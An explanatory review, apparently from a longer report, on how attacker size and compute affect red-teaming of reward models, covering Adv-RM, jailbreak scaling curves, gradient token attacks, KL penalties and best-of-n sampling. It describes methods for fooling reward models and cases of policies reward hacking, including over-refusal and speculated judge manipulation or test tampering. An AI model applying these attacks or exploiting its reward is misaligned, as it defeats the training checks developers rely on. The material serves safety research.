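The parameter ratio is the reward model's parameter count divided by the attacker's. For a reward model with 340 billion parameters and an attack policy with 8 billion, it is 42.5. The ratio misleads when the models come from different generations. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters and a newer Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion, after removing the safety training from both. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the larger model scored 0.32 and the smaller one 0.46.

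They therefore use the capability gap, which compares exam scores instead of parameters. If the attacker scores *s*<sub>a</sub> and the target *s*<sub>t</sub>, the gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(s_a) - \operatorname{logit}(s_t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive gap means the attacker is the more capable model. The logit gives more weight to gains near the ends of the scale. An improvement from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 0.54 to the gap, while one from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.5.

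The capability gap is hard to measure for a reward model, which has no next-token layer and so can't answer exam questions in the usual way. A researcher could instead use the exam score of the language model the reward model was built from, or the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs, but the two may give different gaps.

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations each side uses, can also measure the relative size of attackers that have no model of their own, such as a program that misspells words. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A search that makes a fixed number of queries therefore needs about nine times as much compute against a reward model with 27 billion parameters as against one with 3 billion.

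Doubling the attacker's parameters or halving the reward model's doubles the attacker's size relative to the reward model. But a larger attacker may search better, while a smaller reward model may have more faults to find, so the two changes need separate experiments.

### An 8-billion-parameter attacker against larger reward models

The most direct evidence comes from Adv-RM, which rewards an attack policy when the target scores an answer highly and a second reward model scores it low. Bukharin and colleagues used it against three public reward models, starting the attack policy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each time. The table shows how often each judge rated the target's preferred answer as worse.

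| Target | Target's size relative to the attacker | Success, judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 3.4 times | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 8.8 times | 83.0% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 42.5 times | 78.9% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges found that an attacker with less than a fortieth of the target's parameters still succeeded in almost four out of five attempts. A developer can therefore use a small attack policy to find real faults in a very large reward model.

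It is much less clear whether success falls as the ratio rises. The annotators judged only about 50 answers per target, so the last two human figures have standard errors of more than 5 points, and the 4-point difference between them could easily be chance. The perfect result against the smallest target is harder to explain by chance. If the true success rate there were 90 per cent, 50 successes out of 50 would happen only about once in 200 repetitions.

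The two model judges do not support a steady decline either. Both rated the attack as less successful against the 70-billion-parameter model than against the 340-billion-parameter one, and Llama 405B put its success rate against the smaller model at only 24 per cent. The attacks on the smaller model put gibberish in the middle of long answers, which a language model may miss more easily than a person. That target's base model and Llama 405B both belong to the Llama 3 family, so they may share a weakness, though Bukharin and colleagues did not test this.

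Requiring a model judge to give the same verdict in both orders can also lower the count of successful attacks, because it excludes pairs where the verdict changes with the order. Llama 405B counted especially few successes for TextFooler, the synonym attack. It counted 1 or 2 per cent of those attacks as successful on each target, while people counted between 13 and 20 per cent.

Even with perfect judges, three targets would not give a scaling law, because they differ in model family and training data as well as size. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter target also used a different second reward model than the attacks on the other two, and an accurate second reward model makes the attack easier, whatever the target's size.

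A comparison attack on the same targets did not become less successful as the target grew. Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary 8-billion-parameter policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and used its answers as attacks. People judged 20.0 per cent of them successful against the 27-billion-parameter target, 23.6 per cent against the 70-billion-parameter target and 17.7 per cent against the largest. The standard errors are near 6 points, so these figures are statistically indistinguishable.

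All the attack policies had 8 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether a 1-billion-parameter policy would have done as well, or whether a 70-billion-parameter policy would have reached 100 per cent against every target.

### When only the reward model grows

Gao and colleagues changed the reward model's size while keeping nearly everything else the same. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of their reward models. Their formula for the gold score during reinforcement learning is

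$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it later. Gao and colleagues could use a single α for every reward model, but β fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

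Setting the slope of *R* to zero gives the point where quality peaks:

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*}$$

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to 20.1 nats. A modest fall in β can therefore let a policy train much further before its gold score declines.

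Size helped only with more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size performed close to chance, and larger ones did not pass the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues note that the threshold finding contradicts some of their internal results, so it may be peculiar to this setup. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of size. If that is right, size matters mainly because larger reward models predict preferences more accurately.

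Using a gold model as the judge may exaggerate the benefit of a larger reward model. The gold model had the same GPT-3 architecture as the other models but was bigger than any of them, so the larger reward models were also more like the model that labelled their data. A larger reward model trained on human choices doesn't have that advantage.

Tamber and colleagues found no such steady improvement when they attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2. Their character and word edits succeeded about as often against the largest model as against the smallest, and least often against the middle one. These models span only a factor of eight in size, compared with a factor of 1,000 for Gao and colleagues, so differences between training runs could hide a slow trend. The edits also produce text that a policy in training would rarely write, so a larger reward model could handle fluent answers better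 without becoming harder to fool with misspellings.

### When only the policy grows

It seems natural to expect that a larger training policy will find a reward model's faults sooner. Three experiments give three different answers.

#### The same peak for two sizes of policy

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, each against reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The policies were 100 and 500 times as large as the smaller reward model, and 0.4 and 2 times as large as the larger one.

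The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. But within each comparison, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may mainly change how often the policy gives answers it could already write. A larger policy would then start with better answers, but training would select among them in much the same way.

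"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests only two sizes of policy, both built from GPT-3 models, and warns that a trend could appear with more sizes. It also says that these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that its scaling laws may not hold for policies that can.

#### Larger agents that exploited more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found the opposite in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood glucose and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand, trained agents to maximise them and measured the true reward separately. They varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000 by changing the width and depth of their networks.

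More capable agents got lower true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled self-driving cars that had to join a motorway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. Small agents let their cars join, which slowed the others slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars before the junction. This kept the far more numerous cars on the motorway moving, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

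Larger agents sometimes did better on the true reward as well as the proxy. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a proxy that rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and generally earned more of both rewards.

A phase transition would be a serious problem for testing with small attackers. If only policies above a certain size could exploit a fault in the reward model, a small attacker might not find it, and a series of tests with slightly larger attackers might show no sign of it before the threshold.

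#### Larger policies that hacked less

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Each had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judged whether each response exploited the reward, for instance by refusing a harmless question.

| Policy size | Hacked answers, reward for the decision only | Hacked answers, reward that also checks the answer |
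|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The largest policy hacked less than half as often as the smallest with either reward. With the simpler reward, nearly all of the drop in hacking came before 8 billion parameters. The test used 320 questions, so the difference between 19.1 and 18.3 per cent is two or three answers.

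These rewards were also hand-written rules, and the simpler one suggests why size helped. Apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, it gave +3 for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it. On a harmless question, it gave −1.5 for refusing and +1.5 for answering. A policy that thinks a question has a probability *p* of being risky can expect

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{refuse}] = 3p - 1.5(1-p), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{answer}] = -3p + 1.5(1-p)$$

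Refusing gets more reward than answering whenever *p* is above one third. A small policy that often can't tell what an image shows will therefore refuse many harmless questions, while a larger one that recognises harmless questions gets more reward by answering them. In this setup, getting better at the real task removes much of the reason to exploit the reward. Yao and colleagues did not measure how well each size recognised risky questions, so this explanation is untested.

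The judge also compared each policy's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. With the simpler reward, 54.9 per cent of the largest policy's answers were judged worse than before, so a lower hacking rate did not mean that training had helped.

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal sentence and usually −1 for anything else. Greater skill at the task therefore gave the policy no incentive to avoid the exploit, and the effect of size depended on the training algorithm. With RLOO, which Adv-RM also uses, the policy's answers became worse on 79.5 per cent of harmless questions at 2 billion parameters and on 86.1 per cent at 8 billion. With DAPO, the share fell from 78.2 to 73.9 per cent.

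#### Why the results differ

Gao and colleagues compare policies at the same KL divergence, while the other two studies compare them after training. A larger policy could peak at the same KL divergence as a smaller one and still end up with worse answers if it trained for longer past the peak.

The policies also start with different abilities. Pan and colleagues' agents started without a pretrained language model, so network size limited which strategies they could learn at all. A pretrained language model with 1 billion parameters can already write padding, flattery or a stock refusal. More parameters are unlikely to matter for faults that can be exploited this easily, but they may matter for faults that require a long and plausible false argument.

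The kind of reward also matters. A learned reward model's flaws vary with the type of answer, and many lie in text that no policy has yet written, whereas a hand-written rule has the same flaws everywhere and its designer usually knows them. Gao and colleagues' result is the most relevant of the three because only they used a learned reward model, but it comes from just two sizes of an old model. It gives a developer some reason to think a small policy can stand in for a larger one, but it can't rule out a threshold above 6 billion parameters.

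### The capability gap in jailbreaking

Research on jailbreaks has varied both attacker and target far more thoroughly. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were open models whose safety training they had removed so that none would refuse to help. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts per harmful request to write a prompt that would make the target comply, and an attack succeeded if any attempt worked. For each pair, they kept only the result from the best of four attack methods.

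More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logit of the success rate, which becomes an S-shaped curve when plotted as a percentage:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b$$

The median line for attack success rate (ASR) across targets has slope *k* = 1.73 and intercept *b* = −0.79. When the attacker and target have the same exam score, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31 per cent. The predicted rate reaches 50 per cent when the gap is 0.46 in the attacker's favour.

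Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scores 0.40 on the exam, and the 70-billion-parameter version scores 0.59. If the smaller model attacks the larger one, the gap in logits is −0.41 − 0.36 = −0.77. The line then gives a success logit of 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, or a success rate of about 11 per cent.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the line to forecast how people will fare as attackers, assuming that a person scores 0.898 on the exam. These are the line's predictions for targets with different scores:

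| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | +1.64 | 89% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

The forecast treats a person's attacking skill as fixed and uses an exam score to measure it. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people apply what they learn from one request to the next, which most of the automated attackers can't do. The targets' training also mattered, not just their exam scores. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, perhaps because their safety training was unusually strict.

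#### Whether the curve applies to reward models

The worked example is close to one of Adv-RM's experiments, in which the attack policy also started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the target was a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter version. People judged 83 per cent of the attacks successful, while the jailbreak curve predicts 11 per cent for the two underlying models. The success criteria differ, so the two figures can't be compared exactly, but the gap suggests that the curve is an unreliable guide for choosing an attacker for a reward model.

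Training probably explains much of the difference. Adv-RM's policy had learned from many scores before the test, whereas the jailbreak attackers had instructions and at most 25 attempts. Panfilov and colleagues say that a weak model trained to attack might do much better than expected from its exam score.

Weak jailbreak attackers also fail for some reasons that don't apply to attacks on a reward model. Panfilov and colleagues required the attacker to put its prompts in a fixed format and counted every attempt in the wrong format as a failure. An attack policy can submit any text, and badly formed text may even score well.

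Chat models and reward models also differ in their defences. A more capable chat model may resist attacks because it is better at working out what a user intends and following its safety rules. A reward model cannot refuse, so it has to score every answer, including gibberish, and the attacker needs only one bad answer that scores above the comparison answer. Greater capability could still help a reward model recognise a fluent lie, but it is less obvious why knowledge of law or chemistry would lower the score of a long string of reserved tokens.

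The curve may carry over best to prompted rewriters because, like the jailbreak attackers, they rely on skill with language and make few attempts. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering, and they suspect that persuasion plays a part. A reward model that learned from people's choices may also overrate persuasive writing. To test whether the curve carries over, a researcher could give small and large rewriters the same bad answers and the same number of scores from the reward model, then have people check that the rewritten answers were still bad.

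### When the attacker spends more compute

Gradient-guided token swaps don't need an attacking model, so capability gaps and parameter ratios are of little use in describing them. The size of the target and the amount of searching can still vary.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used GCG, the gradient search described earlier, to attack Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes. They attacked Pythia on six classification tasks, including spam detection, and Qwen2.5 on four classification tasks and one test of harmful requests. Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were sometimes harder to fool, but the trend was noisy and differed between tasks.

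They also measured how much compute each side needs. The defender spends compute on adversarial training, which means retraining the model on successful attacks, and the attacker spends it on more search steps. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the attacker's compute needed for a fixed success rate rose more slowly than the defender's:

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

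If *s* were 0.8, a defender who doubled its compute ten times would use 1,024 times as much, while the attacker would need only 256 times as much to keep the same success rate. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacker's success rate would rise. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, but it did not disappear within the range of sizes Howe and colleagues studied.

These results should carry over to reward models better than the jailbreak curve does, because a spam classifier, like a reward model, turns a text into a score that GCG can raise or lower. As with the injury classifier, though, the match isn't exact. A reward model has no fixed cutoff, and someone has to check that a high-scoring answer is bad.

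*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures jailbreaks of Qwen2.5 models by the compute an attacker needs. Increasing model size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against GCG but left the model nearly as vulnerable to JailBroken, which takes much less compute. Part of the protection against GCG may come just from each search step taking about 14 times as many operations on the larger model.

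A similar split is plausible for reward models. Each step of a token search takes more compute against a larger reward model, but adding bold type, extra length or a stock phrase to an answer takes almost none. Wu and colleagues' fixed transformations often pushed accuracy below chance across reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, which also suggests that size gives little protection against simple changes. A developer who tests only with token swaps could therefore overestimate how much safer a larger reward model is.

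### When both grow

In practice, developers with larger policies tend to have larger reward models too. Gao and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues scaled both together in a 2022 study. As the policy trained, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, much as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with a fixed policy. But a rising score doesn't show whether real quality is rising too, and the effects of the two sizes can't be separated when both change at once.

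The two results give conflicting predictions for what happens when the attacker and the reward model both grow. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model delayed overoptimisation and a larger policy did not make it start sooner, so growing both should help. Howe and colleagues' result suggests the reverse if attack and defence compute grow equally, since the attacker gains more from each doubling. Both predictions could be right, because the first concerns an ordinary policy in training and the second concerns a deliberate search against a model that developers keep retraining.

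Prover–verifier games are another setting for studying how success changes with the attacker's relative size. A prover learns to write solutions that convince a verifier, and the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Because the verifier scores answers, the game is closer to an attack on a reward model than a jailbreak is. Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier adversarially in 2024, but Bukharin and colleagues note that this method needs tasks that a program can check, such as the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. A size relationship found there might not hold for open-ended requests, where there is no reference solution to expose a false but attractive answer.

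To separate the effects, a researcher could train attack policies of four sizes against reward models of four sizes. All the models should come from one family, the reward models should learn from the same comparisons, and the second reward model and the judges should stay the same throughout. If each run took as much computing as Adv-RM's attack policy, the 16 runs would need roughly 3,100 processor-hours, and more for the larger models. People would also need to judge about 1,400 answers for each pairing, instead of 50, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Adv-RM's two largest targets.

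## Which attacker behaves like the policy in training

An attacker that takes little compute is worth running only if it finds faults that the policy would exploit during training. Adv-RM's answers without punctuation and TOMPA's repeated scraps of code both expose real faults, but a policy in training might never write either.

The case for concentrating on likely texts has three premises:

1. A reward model needs to be right only about the answers that the policy writes during training.
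2. The initial policy's probabilities, the KL penalty and the number of samples limit which answers those are.
3. Attackers differ in how probable their texts are under the initial policy.

If this is true, the most informative attacks use texts the policy could learn to write. The opposing view is that developers should run the strongest attack they have, because no policy can write anything worse than the worst possible answer.

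### Where the reward model has to be right

A wrong score does damage only if the policy writes that answer and would earn more reward by writing it more often. Suppose the initial policy answers the bleach question with "yes" once in 500 tries, and the reward model scores that "yes" at 1.0 when people's choices would justify −1.0. If the correct warning scores 2.0, training still favours the warning and the error does no harm. If the warning scores 0.5, training makes the "yes" more common.

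The answers a reward model has to score change during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how high scores correlate with real quality at first, until strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's own training data. A reward model tested only on the initial policy's typical answers could therefore pass the test and still fail halfway through the run.

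Developers also use reward models outside this kind of training. Bukharin and colleagues mention using them to select training data and to moderate a chat model's output. If a reward model filters text that outsiders submit, they can submit anything, with no KL penalty to limit them. Developers may also use a published reward model to train many policies, each starting from different probabilities. The premise is safest for a private reward model used in one training run.

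### How far a KL penalty lets a policy move

For the usual objective with a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra point of score offsets 1/β nats of improbability. With β = 0.1, an answer that is 10 nats (about 22,000 times) less probable than another becomes equally common if it scores one point higher.

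How much protection this gives depends on β. Lambert observes that most RLHF implementations used a KL penalty as of 2026, but that doesn't establish how large the penalty was. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with two coefficients in a single study, and Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. With β = 0.01, one point of score offsets 100 nats of KL divergence. With no penalty, the formula sets no limit, although the policy still has to sample an answer before it can learn from the answer's score.

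Long answers weaken the limit further, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A policy that diverges from its starting point by 0.1 nats per token diverges by about 205 nats over an answer of 2,048 tokens. With β = 0.1, the penalty would subtract about 20 points of reward, so a developer who trains on long answers may have to choose a smaller β to let the policy learn anything.

### The KL cost of one attack string

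Kwa and colleagues calculated what it would cost a policy to use the best string from their gradient attack on Starling. They imagined a policy that behaves like Llama 2 7B-chat 99 per cent of the time and writes the attack string the other 1 per cent. The chat model gives the string a log-probability of −1339.7. If α is the share of answers that use the string and *q* is the string's initial probability, then

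$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \alpha\,(\ln \alpha - \ln q) = 0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.7) = 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

The paper prints a minus sign in front of 1339.70, but its answer of 13.35 fits only a plus.

The expected gain in score has a similar problem. The paper prints the calculation as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which equals 0.0190, but gives the result as 0.02571. Since 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) rounds to 0.02571, the chat model's average score was probably −0.3329, printed without its minus sign. The conference version of Kwa and colleagues' paper has the same mismatch. If the average was negative, the string scores 2.57 points higher than ordinary chat text, rather than the 1.9 implied by the printed figures.

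With β = 0.1, the policy would give up 1.3 points of reward to gain less than 0.03 in either case. It would benefit from the string only if β were below about 0.002. With β = 0.1, the string would have to score more than 130 points above the average for the policy to benefit.

If the log-probability covers all 133 tokens, it averages 10.1 nats per token, compared with 10.4 for tokens picked at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. The string was therefore hardly more likely under the chat model than under random picking, which is unsurprising because the search did not favour probable text.

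### Best-of-n sampling as an attacker

The simplest way to attack with reachable texts is to sample *n* answers from the initial policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. The attacker trains nothing and needs only score access. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of this procedure never exceeds

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

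The limit is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000, and 12.8 for a million. The occasional attack string would take 13.35 nats, which is enough to choose the best of about 1.7 million samples for every prompt.

If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 1.7 million is about five standard deviations above the average. Even with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, that would be a gain of 0.5, nearly 20 times what the attack string adds. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores for the chat model's texts were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side, so the true gain might be somewhat smaller. The comparison still explains why a policy under a KL penalty would favour the best of its ordinary answers over a string it almost never writes.

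In the bleach example, where one answer in 500 is "yes", 1,000 samples have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one "yes". If the reward model scores a "yes" above all the warnings, best-of-*n* finds the fault, and training could find it too.

However, best-of-*n* is practical only at small KL divergences from the starting policy. In an earlier example with invented coefficients, real quality peaked at 20.1 nats, and best-of-*n* would need about 1.5 billion samples per prompt to get that far. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* reports that selecting the best continuation block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth of the samples. Even so, finding no problem with 1,000 samples is little evidence about the later stages of a long training run.

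### Learning in small steps

The number of samples limits a policy less than it seems to, because training changes the probabilities of answers as it goes. One pass through TOMPA's 10,000 training prompts, with eight answers to each, produces 80,000 answers. At the policy's starting probabilities, an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance would probably not be among them.

Suppose a reward model adds a little to the score for each exclamation mark at the end of an answer. The initial policy adds one mark to 1 per cent of its answers and practically never adds ten. Training rewards the answers with one mark, so they become common. Answers with two marks then start to appear, and training rewards those even more. The policy can end up writing ten marks every time, although none of its early samples had ten.

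If ten marks raised the score but any smaller number lowered it, training would never reach ten. Whether a policy can reach a text therefore depends on the texts in between as well as the text's initial probability. A token search also moves in small steps, but it can swap any token for any other, while a policy has to move through answers it already writes occasionally.

#### What TOMPA's mapping changes

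TOMPA gives the clearest example of small updates moving a policy far from its starting point. In one version, Zhang and colleagues used a policy and a reward model with the same vocabulary and scrambled the policy's tokens with a fixed random permutation. They trained the policy with ordinary GRPO updates but no KL penalty. Before training, 9 of 800 scrambled answers outscored GPT-5's, and the mean score was −18.15. After training, all 800 outscored GPT-5's, with a mean of 43.78 against GPT-5's 17.48.

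This version decodes the scrambled tokens into text and scores that text in the reward model's normal chat format, so the high scores don't depend on skipping the decoding step. The examples repeat ordinary vocabulary, such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", among fragments of several languages.

But the mapping makes the attack policy a poor model of a policy in training, which is scored on the text it actually wrote. Scrambled English amounts to random tokens, each with a surprisal of about 11.8 nats under an ordinary policy with a vocabulary of 128,000. The attack therefore starts exploring from texts that an ordinary policy would almost never write.

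The final strings might still incur a smaller KL penalty than random tokens, because language models tend to continue repetitions. The mean score is 26.3 points above GPT-5's. With β = 0.1, that lead would offset 263 nats, or 0.13 nats per token over 2,048 tokens, and only extremely predictable text could stay within that limit. With β = 0.01, the limit rises to 1.3 nats per token, and a repetitive string might fit within it. Zhang and colleagues do not report the probability an unscrambled policy would assign to these strings, but a single pass through the initial policy would measure it.

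### The case for the strongest attack

Tiwari and colleagues say that gradient attacks on reward models establish "worst-case bounds". The reasoning is simple. Whatever a policy writes is one of all possible strings, so its highest-scoring bad answer can't score above the highest-scoring bad string of all:

$$\max_{y \,\in\, \text{bad answers the policy writes}} r(x,y) \;\le\; \max_{y \,\in\, \text{all bad answers}} r(x,y)$$

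A developer who knew the right-hand side would not have to predict the next run's penalty, answer length, algorithm or policy size. This helps because a reward model may stay in use while all of these change.

Heavy-tailed errors strengthen the case, because they can make a KL penalty useless. For example, a reward model might give the initial policy's outputs scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*². Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand would add about 2 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in 10¹² to one in a million would also add about 2 points, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.00001 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved in general that, with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence while being no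 better than the initial policy. Best-of-*n* with a few thousand samples would seldom reveal a tail like this, so a developer would need a stronger search.

Future policies might also reach texts that present ones can't. A reader of the online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which presents the same theorem, objected that training has to sample extreme texts before a policy can learn them, and that developers would easily notice such outliers. The author who replied called this fair and now said the behaviour could be "difficult" to detect, rather than "impossible", but still worried that later forms of reinforcement learning might optimise well even in situations that never occur in training, in ways people cannot observe. Wang and colleagues likewise expect exploitation to escalate with capability, from padding and flattery to manipulating the judge and finally tampering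 with the tests. A policy that understood reward models well enough might write an effective attack at its first attempt, without working up to it in small steps.

These are good reasons to want a bound, but a gradient search doesn't provide one, because it can miss the highest-scoring string. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't rule out a much heavier tail. Even if a search finds that string, the policy may never produce anything like it.

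A strong search is still useful for checking the tail of the reward distribution. The attack on Starling found a score of 2.24, whereas a score in the hundreds would have forced a developer to doubt the KL penalty itself. Scores for ordinary chat text also looked light-tailed. Scores for random tokens were more ambiguous, with one outlier that might point to a heavy tail.

Light tails aren't enough to make training safe either. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee that quality keeps rising also requires the reward model's errors to be independent of real quality, and they think the two are not independent in practice. They suggest this dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

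### An ordinary policy compared with an attack policy

Adv-RM's experiments allow a fairly direct comparison because Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the same reward model. Ordinary training gave the best results after 50 steps, but they continued to 150 so that the policy would overoptimise, then counted its answers as attacks.

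| Policy | Objective | Test prompts, standard criterion | Test prompts, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, trained three times too long | A high score from the target | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | An above-average score from the target and a very low one from a second reward model | 100% | 100% |

The overoptimised policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Bukharin and colleagues say that these answers weren't necessarily worse than the initial policy's. Adv-RM trained a policy from the same starting point, but its objective led to very different texts, so they can't be used to predict what ordinary training will produce.

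Overoptimisation can be harmful even though these percentages are low. An attack counts as a success only if the answer is worse than the initial policy's, while overoptimisation is a fall in quality from the policy's own peak. If average quality starts at 0, peaks at 1.0 and drops to 0.4, the policy has lost most of what it gained, but few of its answers may be worse than those it gave at the start. Training for longer than 150 steps might also have produced worse answers.

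Quirks are also harder to judge than gibberish. On the three public reward models, people counted roughly a fifth of the overtrained policies' answers as successful attacks. Depending on the reward model, the figure was between 7 and 32 per cent with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, and between 3 and 19 per cent with Llama 405B.

A trial run of ordinary training is therefore the most realistic attacker, but on its own it is a poor way to find faults. Bukharin and colleagues write that measuring how long training lasts before reward hacking begins had been the only reliable test of robustness, and that people could easily miss small faults. An attack policy's answers are much easier to recognise as bad. Retraining the reward model on them also made later policy training more stable, so the faults that Adv-RM finds may share causes with those that ordinary policies exploit, even where the answers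 look nothing alike.

### Edits, optimised tokens and trained policies on the same reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution from 0 to 1. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its last estimate is the final score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first mistake, and its lowest step score is the final score.

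| Attack | Skywork, 1.5 billion | Skywork, 7 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited solutions | Not tested | Average change from rewording at most 0.04; from a false assumption, −0.15 | Average change from rewording at most 0.03; from a false assumption, −0.78 |
| 100 optimised tokens added to flawed solutions, new problems | 0.305 → 0.924 | 0.320 → 0.377 | 0.287 → 0.245 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% | Not tested | Reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |

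GPT-4o made the edits, either rewording solutions without changing the mathematics or damaging the link between question and solution. Rewording changed the scores of both models tested this way very little. When the numbers in the question no longer matched those in the solution, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. When the question belonged to another problem, the published averages show a slightly larger drop for Qwen, but according to the paper's text, Skywork penalised the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it. It is therefore unclear which model has that weakness.

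#### A weakness for style that edits missed

Answers from a trained policy suggested that style affects the scores Skywork's reward model gives, although the edits had suggested that it has almost no effect. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the smaller Skywork model, then scored it on problems from the next year's contest. The average score was 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions but kept the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent.

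When GPT-4o rephrased ordinary solutions, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores fell by only 0.02 on average. The two tests used reward models of different sizes, which could explain part of the gap. A more worrying possibility is that the reward model is insensitive to style in ordinary solutions but highly sensitive to the particular style that emerges in training. Editing ordinary solutions would not reveal this.

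The optimised tokens came closer to the trained policy on this model. Tiwari and colleagues gave each of 100 positions a probability for every token in the vocabulary, adjusted the probabilities by gradient, and gradually forced each position to settle on one token. They optimised the tokens on eight flawed solutions and tested them on eight others. The resulting tokens were typically words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting. These also appear in polished mathematical prose, and the trained policy learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. In this case, the gradient attack and the policy seem to have exploited related faults in the reward model.

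#### A fault that the gradient attack could not express

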